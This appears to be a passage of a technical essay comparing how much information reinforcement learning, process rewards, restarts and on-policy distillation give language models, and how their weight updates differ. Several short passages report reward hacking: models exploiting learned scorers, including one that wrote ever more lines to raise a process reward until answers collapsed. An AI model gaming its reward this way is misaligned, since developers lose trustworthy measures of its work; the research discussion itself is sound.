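The same thing happens at the level of whole answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the pass rate p is below 25% or above 75%, the signal-to-noise ratio of N attempts is less than 4N × p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1% or 99%, 16 attempts therefore give a ratio below 0.64. Since September 2025, their preprint has carried a notice that it contains an unspecified issue and that its results may change. But this bound also follows from Suk and Duan's formula for the expected update, if the baseline is the exact pass rate.

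### Baselines, groups and batches

Developers can reduce the noise without changing the reward by subtracting a baseline, the part of the reward that was predictable from the question. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the model's expected reward on that question as the best baseline. Without a baseline, successes in the 1,000-choice example would push every weight by 0.5 and failures would leave the weights unchanged. The average push would be the same, but the variance would double, so the example would need 50,000 episodes instead of 25,000.

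A baseline helps more when the pass rate, p, is higher. If right and wrong attempts have gradients of similar size, subtracting p from the reward divides the noise by 1/(1 − p). This is a factor of 100 at a pass rate of 99% but only 1.01 at 1%, so a baseline barely helps on hard problems.

GRPO estimates its baseline from a group of attempts, which adds some noise. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), this noise becomes negligible as the group grows. GRPO's error then approaches the error it would have with the true expected reward as the baseline, and no other baseline that depends only on the question does better. But if the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups mean fewer questions. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the optimal group size depends on how much gradients vary between questions compared with how much they vary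 between attempts at the same question.

None of this makes a mark more informative. The training program calculates the baseline from marks it already has. A larger batch adds marks, but some only repeat information about the answer key that other marks already gave. Even those reduce the noise, because two attempts with the same answer contain different detours and wording, which partly cancel out. So a developer can reduce gradient noise with more computation alone, even after learning the whole answer key. A smaller step size has a similar effect, because it spreads the averaging over many updates.

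### Next-token gradients are noisy too

A text gives a target token at every position, but the target is only the token the writer happened to use. Suppose that token A follows a certain phrase in 60% of texts and token B in 40%, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. The gradient for A's score is +0.5 when the text has A and −0.5 when it has B, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.24. The signal equals the noise after 24 texts, the same number as for the decisive choice in reinforcement learning.

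As the model improves, the signal shrinks but the noise doesn't. When the model's probability for A reaches 59%, the average push is only 0.01, and it takes about 2,400 texts for the signal to equal the noise. At exactly 60%, the model has nothing left to learn, but every text still pushes the weight up or down. The signal is similarly weak throughout the vocabulary late in pretraining, when only about 8% of the loss is still reducible according to the Chinchilla fit.

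Next-token prediction still has the advantage that each training signal comes from a known position. A surprising name in one sentence doesn't change the sign of the gradient for a calculation in the next. In reinforcement learning, an arithmetic slip at the end of an episode reverses the gradient for every token before it.

### Is the reward "all signal"?

Millidge argues that the reward's single bit is "all signal", though he adds in a footnote that the signal may have high variance. He is right on average, because the parts of the update unrelated to the reward cancel out, but Morris and colleagues point out that this takes repeated sampling. In a single episode of the 1,000-choice example, the true gradient accounts for about 1/25,000 of the update's average squared length.

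Whether imitation singles out the decisive choice better than reinforcement learning depends on how the demonstrator makes the other choices. If the demonstrator always picks A at the decisive choice and picks at random elsewhere, the signal equals the total noise after about 1,000 demonstrations, compared with 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. But people have habits, and if the demonstrator always makes the same 999 irrelevant choices too, the model learns those just as strongly. The decisive choice then accounts for 1/1,000 of the squared length of the update, however many demonstrations there are. In reinforcement learning, its share is also 1/1,000 after one episode, but averaging the updates over more episodes raises this to about 1/500 after 25 and about half after 25,000.

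Millidge's argument is therefore strongest when developers can run many attempts and the available demonstrations contain many irrelevant habits. With few attempts, reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways unrelated to the reward, but these changes are random and differ from one training run to the next.

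## How much does the gap shrink when feedback is denser?

The one-bit limit comes from the developer's choice to give one pass-or-fail mark per episode. If each of T tokens gets its own right-or-wrong score, Schulman's derivation still holds, but the scores together can have up to T bits of entropy. A 10,000-token episode could then provide up to 10,000 bits.

Suppose a model has to guess ten hidden coin tosses. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a single right-or-wrong mark for the whole sequence carries 0.011 bits on average. Marking each toss separately gives ten bits, which reveals the sequence after one attempt.

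Scores reach this maximum only if each one is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss to someone who knows the text and the other scores. Copying the final mark onto every token produces 10,000 scores but still at most one bit. If a scorer marks whether a 20-step solution is still on course at each step, and no solution recovers from an error, the marks only show where the first error was, if there was one. It could be at any of the 20 steps or absent, so the marks carry at most 4.4 bits. If a scorer flags 2% of tokens, each score carries at most 0.14 bits on average, or about 1,400 bits for the episode.

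Feedback can also be dense without adding information. A score adds information only if it depends on something besides the model's weights, the text and the marks already given. PPO's value network, for example, gets all its information about the task from earlier marks, so its estimates spread the reward over the tokens but add no bits.

### Scores for each step

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, usually produced by a process reward model, a second network that takes the solution so far and scores its latest step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, treats these models as a way of dividing up the final reward. That description fits Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling several continuations and checking how many reach the right answer, so all its labels derive from the answer key. A process reward model trained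 on people's judgements of each step also draws on those people's knowledge.

A stronger model acting as judge can do the same. In TARL, a language model judges each turn of a tool-using agent's attempt. According to Zhang's survey, this raised the pass rate on τ-bench, a test of such agents, by more than 6% over strong reinforcement learning baselines. TARL also mixed maths problems into the training, so the judge may not account for all of the gain.

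DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it released R1 in January 2025. It gave three reasons:

- General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- Models learn to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process.

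A small experiment reproduced the third problem. In a 2026 solo course project at Stanford, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems with Math-Shepherd's scorer. Each line of a solution counted as a step, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48%, then fell to zero by around step 80, with adapters of every size and with full fine-tuning. The model had learned to write more and more lines until it ran out of room for an answer. The updates grew to about nine times their normal size before the answers got long, so instability may have started the collapse.

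Researchers have since found ways around some of the problems DeepSeek listed. A method called PURE values a step by the lowest score that follows it instead of the sum of those scores. Ten extra lines scoring 0.9 each would add 9 to the sum, but they can't raise the minimum. An agent's turns are ready-made steps, which helps with the first problem. The second is still unsolved, and it is worse for agents because nobody can tell whether a web search was a good idea until the results arrive. Of the 42 papers that Zhang's survey analysed in full, 32 proposed methods for handling intermediate results that are hard to check.

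### Restarts from the middle of an attempt

A training program can also return to an intermediate point in an attempt, have the model continue from there several times, and compare the rewards. The continuations share the same beginning, so any differences in reward must come from what happened afterwards.

In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, suppose the decisive choice is the 900th. If every continuation starts just before it, and the update leaves out the first 899 choices, the signal equals the noise after about 2,500 continuations instead of 25,000 episodes. Each continuation is also a tenth as long as a full episode. But continuations that start after the decisive choice provide no information about it.

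At Meta, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, asked a model to find the first faulty step in one of its own failed attempts, then restarted it just before that step. For each problem, the model trained on four of these continuations and four ordinary attempts. On programming problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct reached a given pass rate two to three times faster with this method than with GRPO. Restarting at random steps was no faster than GRPO.

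The model was not very good at finding its errors. About half of its restarts came after the first error, as identified by Claude Opus 4.5, and so kept the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the restart came early enough, and in 16.3% when it didn't. The programming experiment also used the same problems for training and evaluation, with different tests, so it provides little evidence about new problems. When Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems, their method had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. But the model's score on the olympiad benchmark itself fell from 26.0% before training to 25.5%.

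Restarting an episode partway through produces a new score for each continuation. On a maths problem with a single answer, these scores mainly reduce noise, but in programming they can also provide new information. The model's own estimate of where it went wrong comes from its existing weights, so it adds no outside information.

### A teacher's probabilities at every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage then differs from token to token:

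advantage of a token = log p(token) under the teacher − log p(token) under the student

The student from the four-token example gives 20 a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.01, writing 20 has an advantage of −3.9. If the teacher gives 14 a probability of 0.97, compared with the student's 0.2, writing 14 has an advantage of +1.6.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, includes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores where the student began to go wrong, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

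Distillation gives the student new information from a separate teacher's weights, even if the student never succeeds at the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends it for tasks too hard for the student to learn from rewards, if a competent teacher exists and the student can produce attempts in a usable form.

To measure the benefit of denser feedback, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the same level in fewer than ten steps. The lab reports that distillation took 7–10 times fewer steps and 50–100 times less computation. The reduction in computation was larger because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

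This is a large saving, but far smaller than the increase in the number of scores, which would be 10,000-fold for a 10,000-token attempt. It also doesn't count the training that produced the teacher. The teacher differed from the student only through reinforcement learning, so distillation delivered the same small amount of information about the answer keys faster, but couldn't add to what the teacher's rewards had provided.

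The post reproduces a comparison by the Qwen team that used a different teacher. Reinforcement learning took a model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation took it to 74.4% in 1,800.

The saving is modest partly because the scores contain overlapping information. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 64 attempts at one maths problem, using the teacher's scores for only the first part of each attempt. Scores beyond the first 1,024 tokens improved accuracy very little, even though attempts were up to 7,168 tokens long.

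The later scores were still useful on their own. Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. This reduced the difference between student and teacher by about 92% on the trained block and by 46.5–70.4% on the others, so much of what the student could learn from one block was also available in another. The experiment used a single problem and didn't measure bits, but the reductions are what one would expect if the scores don't meet the condition for reaching T bits.

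Repeated attempts at one problem can still be useful. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single maths problem, and the student approximately matched its teacher on the AIME. Even after the student reliably gets the answer right, the teacher can still correct its working.

### Written criticism and the environment's replies

Written criticism can carry far more bits than a score, as Ye and colleagues calculated, but it adds new information only if the critic has information that the model lacks. When the model criticises itself, as in the CAPO method, the criticism can only redistribute information already in the model and its rewards.

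Samanta and colleagues compared their restarts with one form of this, Critique-GRPO. The model revises each attempt in response to a critique, then trains on the original attempts and the best revision. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the results were within three points of ordinary GRPO on six benchmarks, including olympiad maths, common sense and physics, so in this case a much higher ceiling did not lead to much more learning.

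An agent can also learn to predict what its tools will return, which was Schulman's counterexample to the one-bit limit. In one set-up cited in Zhang's survey, attempts at software tasks averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If half of those tokens were tool output, with a reducible loss of 0.23 bits each as in the Chinchilla fit, one attempt would provide about 15,000 bits. All of this is new information, though much of it might be about particular files and of no use elsewhere. Training programs can easily discard it. For example, the distillation recipe in *What Broke & Why* leaves tool tokens out of the loss.

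### Methods for reasoning and for agents

Of the 56 methods at the centre of Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or for both, and four are for groups of agents. The number of papers shows what researchers are working on, not what companies use. These examples cover the main approaches:

| Setting | Approach | Example | Information beyond the marks already given |
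|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Sample continuations from points in the attempt | VinePPO | New marks, often about the same answer key |
| Reasoning | Compare token probabilities in the model's own right and wrong solutions | T-REG | None |
| Agents | Train a critic that can see the right answer | SWEET-RL | The right answer |
| Agents | Have a language model review each turn afterwards | HCAPO | Whatever the reviewer knows |
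| Agents | Measure how much each turn raises the estimated chance of success | IGPO | None, if the model makes the estimate itself |

Methods for reasoning can restart easily because the text so far is nearly all that matters. An agent may have changed a database or sent a message, so restarting properly means restoring the whole environment. Many methods for agents therefore judge finished attempts. Zhang warns that a reviewer's estimate of what would have happened is only a guess unless someone checks it against real restarts, and that knowing the outcome doesn't show whether a decision was good or just lucky.

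Some methods save computation but aren't designed to add information. CARL updates the model only at decisions where the model was uncertain. In the CARL paper's tests, this matched ordinary training with 72% fewer gradient updates, which fits Akgül and colleagues' finding that most of the useful changes happen at uncertain tokens.

### Does denser feedback need a larger adapter?

If capacity has to match the number of bits, a rank-1 adapter should fall behind full fine-tuning as feedback becomes denser. Gernitis tested this by comparing outcome rewards, process rewards and distillation at five LoRA ranks, with three runs of each:

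| Feedback | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark per attempt | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Score for every step (best point before collapse) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's score for every token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank made no clear difference with any of the three. This student project used one small model and only 100 test problems. That number of problems alone gives an uncertainty of about five points, so the project could have missed a modest effect.

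Gernitis concludes that the bit count is wrong about capacity, but the test was probably too short to show that. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or fewer than 2.5 million token scores. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters and could store roughly 2 million bits. The scores would fill it only if nearly every one added a full bit of new information, which is very unlikely given the overlap that Yao and colleagues found. The TinyLoRA student described earlier is stronger evidence that dense feedback can fit into a small change, at least when the teacher differs little from the student.

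Larger-scale results don't rule out a capacity limit. In Thinking Machines Lab's maths experiments, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after training on written solutions and by 6% after distillation. The adapter was already behind when distillation began, so the remaining gap may come from the earlier stage.

The densest feedback produced the lowest accuracy in Gernitis's table. The teacher providing that feedback typically wrote about 3,200 tokens per solution, but the student had to stop at 1,536, so imitating the teacher may have taught the student to write solutions that exceeded its limit.

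### Learning the scorer's mistakes

Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This protects against some kinds of cheating, but text can be probable without being good. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) points out that when a student gets stuck in a repetitive loop, the teacher may also assign high probability to more repetition, so its scores no longer correct the student. If the student has made an error, the teacher may split its probability between continuing the faulty argument and correcting it, and its scores can then push the student in the wrong direction. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that agreeing with the teacher on each token does not guarantee a good solution.

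More scores can make a student worse. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 30.2% on MATH-500 when trained on all the scores and 38.4% when trained on a random 80% of them. Dropping scores at random shouldn't change the average update, so this result may depend on the training settings.

The reward depends on the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's, so a token at 0.001 and 0.0001 gets the same reward as one at 0.8 and 0.08. In their next experiment, which is easier to interpret, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards. A fifth of these had low probability under both models but made up half of the total reward. Replacing that fifth with other tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

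Adding a reliable final reward doesn't always make up for a bad scorer. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports that in a simple weighted sum of the two signals, one can overwhelm the other or they can cancel out.

More training doesn't remove a scorer's consistent errors either. Suppose that in the 1,000-choice example a scorer correctly scores the decisive choice but, at ten of the irrelevant ones, always scores one option higher for no good reason. Every episode then pushes all eleven choices toward the higher-scored options, so averaging can't cancel the ten errors as it cancels the random pushes from an end-of-episode mark.

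## How precisely can each kind of training reach a computation inside the network?

Training converts any kind of feedback into weight changes in two steps. The first step determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each token in a text. The second determines which weights to change to do so.

Both kinds of training use backpropagation to calculate exactly how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of each token. They differ in how precisely they identify which tokens should become more or less likely. Next-token prediction has the correct token at every position, while an end-of-episode reward gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, and only comparing many attempts can reveal which tokens deserved it. Reinforcement learning can therefore adjust the weights that produced a particular token even when that token didn't contribute to the reward.

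Suppose three computations contribute to the score of "14" in the four-token model, each through its own weight. On this prompt, the one that multiplies before adding has an activity of 2, the one that retrieves similar sums has an activity of 1, and the one that handles spelling has an activity of 0. The score changes with each weight at a rate equal to that computation's activity. In next-token prediction, if the next token in the text is 14, the error is 0.8, so with a step size of 1 the weights move by 1.6, 0.8 and 0. In reinforcement learning, if the model samples 14 and is rewarded, they move by 1.28, 0.64 and 0. Both methods leave the spelling weight unchanged and move the other two in the same 2:1 ratio.

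Even an exact gradient measures only each computation's effect on the token's probability. In this example, recall gets a third of the movement, although the developer may have wanted the model to multiply. If two computations both raise the probability of the right answer, neither method's feedback indicates which one the developer would prefer.

### A habit that costs a tenth of a percentage point

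The following arithmetic is illustrative. Suppose a model rounds its intermediate results too early in half of its attempts at every question, and that this lowers the pass rate from 50.05% to 49.95%. A policy gradient in effect compares the attempts that contain the habit with those that don't. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such a comparison. With N attempts, half of them in each group, it is

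√(0.25 ÷ (N/2) + 0.25 ÷ (N/2)) = 1 ÷ √N

This equals the effect of 0.001 when N is one million. For a habit that occurs in a share f of attempts and changes the pass rate p by d, the number of episodes that makes the effect equal one standard error is

p(1 − p) ÷ (f(1 − f) × d²)

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, with its 5.3 million episodes, can serve as a yardstick:

| Share of attempts with the habit | Episodes for one standard error | Standard errors after 5.3 million episodes |
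|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.4 |
| 1% | 25 million | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 250 million | 0.15 |

Training applies every update, whether or not the evidence so far is statistically significant, and the pushes add up. The part due to the habit's real effect grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the random part grows with the square root of that number, so their ratio is the number of standard errors in the table. At one standard error, the total push has an 84% chance of pointing the right way. At 2.3 the chance is 99%, and at 0.46 it is 68%, not much better than a coin toss.

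A real network would probably need more episodes than this, because all its tokens share the same weights. Larger effects take far fewer episodes to find. At a frequency of 50%, a habit that lowers the success rate by one percentage point takes only 10,000 episodes to find, and one that lowers it by ten points takes 100.

Next-token prediction instead responds to how often writers round early. If they never do, every text trains the model against rounding early at the exact place where rounding would begin, and a single text is enough to show the direction of the change. If 60% of texts round early, training raises the model's rate of early rounding from 50% to 60%, even though this reduces accuracy. Next-token prediction locates the habit much faster than reinforcement learning does, but its training signal doesn't measure whether the habit does any harm.

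### Habits that never vary

Attempts with and without the habit can't be compared if all of them contain it or none do. When all of them do, the habit's tokens are so predictable that their gradient is close to zero anyway. Even at a frequency of one in a million, the habit in the example would need 250 billion episodes.

The habit also has to vary between attempts at the same question, because GRPO compares those attempts with each other. Suppose the model always rounds early on geometry problems and never on algebra problems. Half of all episodes may contain the habit, but in each group either all 16 attempts round early or none do. The rewards then provide no direct evidence about the habit, however many groups there are.

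Next-token prediction can change both kinds of fixed habit if someone supplies the right text. If the model gives early rounding a probability of 0.999 and the text continues differently, the loss on that token is about 10 bits and the gradient is nearly as strong as it can be. Text that contains the habit only strengthens it.

Neither method provides a signal about a computation that changes no token's probability on the training texts. Suppose a computation produces a number h, which the network multiplies by a weight w before adding it to a token's score. The gradient for the weights that produce h contains w as a factor, so if w is zero, that gradient is zero. The gradient for w contains h as a factor, so training could still connect the computation to the output if doing so would help. But if the computation is active only on inputs that never occur in training, h is also zero throughout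 training, and so is the gradient for w. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and can weaken an unused computation regardless of what it does.

### Drift

If a phrase has no effect on the reward, reinforcement learning's expected change to its probability is zero. But each success raises the probability of whatever the attempt contained, and each failure lowers it, so the phrase's probability follows a random walk.

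Suppose the phrase occurs in half of all attempts, half the attempts succeed, and each episode moves the phrase's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), up or down by 0.00025. After 5.3 million episodes, the typical net movement is 0.00025 × √5,300,000, or about 0.58. This would take the phrase from 50% of attempts to either 64% or 36%, and another run could easily go the other way. Halving the step size would halve the movement. Drift slows as a phrase becomes very rare or nearly universal, because attempts then rarely differ in whether they contain it.

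Morris and colleagues distinguish features that correlate with the reward from features that don't, but a neutral phrase can correlate with the reward without getting a steady push from the policy gradient. Suppose the model tends to write "therefore" after a good substitution, so the word is more common in successful attempts. But for any given text so far, the gradient of the next word's log-probability averages zero over the words the model might write. If success doesn't depend on whether it writes "therefore" at that point, the average stays zero after multiplication by the advantage.

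Shared weights do push the word's frequency steadily in one direction. If one weight raises the probability of both the substitution and the word, training increases that weight because of the substitution, and the word becomes more common too. More episodes average out the random walk but not this side effect. Next-token prediction also has side effects through shared weights, but training on later texts corrects those that make the model's predictions worse. In reinforcement learning, nothing corrects a change that leaves the reward the same, unless the developer adds a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. That term pulls the model back toward its original habits, whether good or bad.

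When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, gibberish appeared in its working, which may be an example of drift. A reward for the final answer doesn't keep the working readable, as long as the model still does the right calculations. The experiment doesn't show whether random pushes or side effects caused the change.

### Which weights change?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Despite its coarse feedback, reinforcement learning left at least two-thirds of the weights effectively unchanged, and 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning changed nearly all the weights.

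Several groups have since found the same split. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test better suited to the number format in which models store their weights. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model in different ways in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compared updates across tasks.

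| Source | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6–15% | 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–18.8% | 36–92% |
| Shen and colleagues | 8.1% | 77.2% |
| *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* | 7% | 80% |

This split has exceptions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists one model with 60% of its weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse changes after supervised training on a model's own correct answers (91% of weights unchanged). DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced dense changes when the answers were unlike the model's own (about 7% unchanged). They conclude that the source of the text matters more than the type of training.

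On-policy distillation, which gives dense feedback on the student's own text, fits this reasonably well. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, it left 51.6% of the weights unchanged. If only the density of feedback mattered, distillation should have changed about as many weights as supervised fine-tuning did.

### Rounding

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the weights left unchanged by reinforcement learning to the use of the 16-bit bfloat16 format in training. When they repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the model performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that most weights get no gradient during reinforcement learning.

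In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value because their updates were too small for the format to store. Bfloat16 can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. In one step, Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs.

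For a weight of 0.02, the smallest visible change is about 0.00008, which takes 26 steps in the same direction. Over a run of 400 steps, steps in a consistent direction would move the weight by 0.0012, which is easily visible. Steps in random directions would typically move it by only 0.00006, which usually isn't visible. A weight of 0.0005 can change visibly in one step. The weights that appear to change are therefore mostly those that are small or that training keeps moving in the same direction.

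*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms, on a 30-billion-parameter model in five reinforcement learning set-ups, that the sparsity appears when the program converts the weights to the 16-bit format and isn't present in the underlying update. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent changed even fewer weights than AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser.

A large part of the difference between the two kinds of training may come from their learning rates. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at rates that are safe for supervised fine-tuning (above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs), so developers use smaller ones. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports an average update length of 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning, about 250 times as long.

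### Do the changes land in special places?

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but argue that training does tend to change certain weights more than others. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, using different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap between runs that differed only in their random seed.

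According to Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning tends to change weights away from a matrix's principal directions, the pairs of input and output directions that the matrix connects most strongly. It rotates these directions far less than supervised fine-tuning does. In a representative layer, Shen and colleagues measured rotations of more than 10 degrees for supervised fine-tuning, about 1 degree for distillation and less than half a degree for reinforcement learning.

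Zhu and colleagues also scrambled the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then trained the model. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the existing weights determine where the visible changes occur, largely regardless of what the reward is for.

This is weaker evidence for a preference that goes beyond rounding. All runs from one starting model begin with the same small weights, so rounding alone would make their visible changes overlap. Scrambling a layer changes which of its weights are small, so rounding alone would also move the visible changes. In Shen and colleagues' data, 73% of reinforcement learning's visible changes fell on the smallest 30% of the weights, compared with 32% for supervised fine-tuning. A much smaller update would also rotate the principal directions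 less, regardless of which weights it changed.

Zhu and colleagues also tried training only part of the network. Training the half of the weights most aligned with the principal directions gave the worst results, while training the roughly 70% that were small or not principal worked nearly as well as training all of them. Their conclusion that principal directions are ineffective for reinforcement learning seems too strong, because TinyLoRA works only within each matrix's strongest principal directions and still improves reasoning. Reinforcement learning can therefore use these directions, though it may tend not to change them when all the weights are trained.

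### Same places, unrelated directions

Two runs can change the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* measured the cosine similarity between updates for different tasks, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For supervised fine-tuning, its absolute value ranged from about 0.1 to 1, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. For reinforcement learning, it averaged about 0.00001. The paper regards this as a reason a model can learn several tasks by reinforcement learning without one damaging another. *Sparsity Curse* also found nearly perpendicular updates, and interprets them as random shortcuts through the space of possible weights.

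Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions have a typical cosine of 1 ÷ √7,000,000,000, which is also about 0.00001. The measured value is therefore to be expected if each task needed its own separate change, or if most of each update was drift. Comparing two runs on the same task with different random seeds could help distinguish these explanations, since only useful changes should recur.

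Studies of rank suggest that the useful part of reinforcement learning's weight updates may be small. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) split each matrix's update into rank-1 pieces and found that the largest piece accounts for the gains in reasoning. This piece also grows almost linearly during training, so the early part of a run can be used to predict where it will end up. We would expect such steady growth if training kept moving the weights in a consistent direction, but not if they followed a random walk.

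This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, if the updates combine one strong, consistent change with thousands of weak ones. Rank counts every direction in which a matrix changes, however slightly, so a rank-1 change plus a little noise has full rank.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) explains that researchers testing the largest piece scale it up to the length of the whole update before adding it to the original model. If the piece makes up a tenth of the update's squared length, the scaling multiplies it by 3.2. Good results therefore show that the direction is sufficient when amplified, but they don't show what the rest of the update did in the trained model.

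### Why does reinforcement learning disturb so little else?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings for each. They then measured forgetting by testing the models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses, especially when the new task was maths.

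The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained only 34–58%.

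In that experiment, the network only had to name a digit of the right parity (odd or even), so many different answers were correct. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "9". Reinforcement learning removes "9" and keeps the other two in proportion, so "4" rises to 75% and "8" to 25%. The new probabilities are log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32 bits, from the original ones. If the training labels always give "8", supervised fine-tuning also reaches a perfect score, but it ends log₂(1 ÷ 0.2), or 2.3 bits, from the original probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy gradients end at the successful policy closest to the starting one.

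Reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving old abilities comes from training on the model's own text. Training a model to imitate only its own right answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, so penalising wrong answers wasn't essential. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched GRPO. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels for the image task to minimise the KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

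*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a matching difference in Qwen2.5-32B's outputs, where supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

Both results limit how large drift can have been in these runs, but they don't rule it out, because a benchmark score can stay the same while habits that don't affect it change. They also describe how much behaviour changes overall. A method that stays close to the original model also preserves that model's unwanted habits, unless they lower the reward.

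### Does a small update mean a targeted one?

A sparse or low-rank update does not show that training found the mechanism responsible for a behaviour and changed only that. Changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters 0.02% of its weights, but that update has full rank and can affect every input. A rank-1 update to the same matrix can change all 16.8 million weights. Its effect depends on a single direction in the input, but many unrelated texts may have a component in that direction.

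The updates aren't confined to one part of the network either. A fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues found the updated weights in nearly every matrix. When they repeated the training with all the other weights frozen, they got an almost identical model. But they had chosen which weights to train from the results of the first run, and they reused its data and settings. The experiment shows that training could leave out the weights that barely moved, but it doesn't show what the updated weights compute.

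To show that training had targeted a mechanism, researchers would need to identify a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform a recognisable function. They could then take models that perform equally well, switch the circuit off before and after each kind of training, and compare the effects. Mukherjee, Zhu, Shenfeld and their colleagues compare weights, outputs and, in one case, activations, but none of them tests an identified circuit this way. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism by which a larger change in outputs disrupts old abilities.

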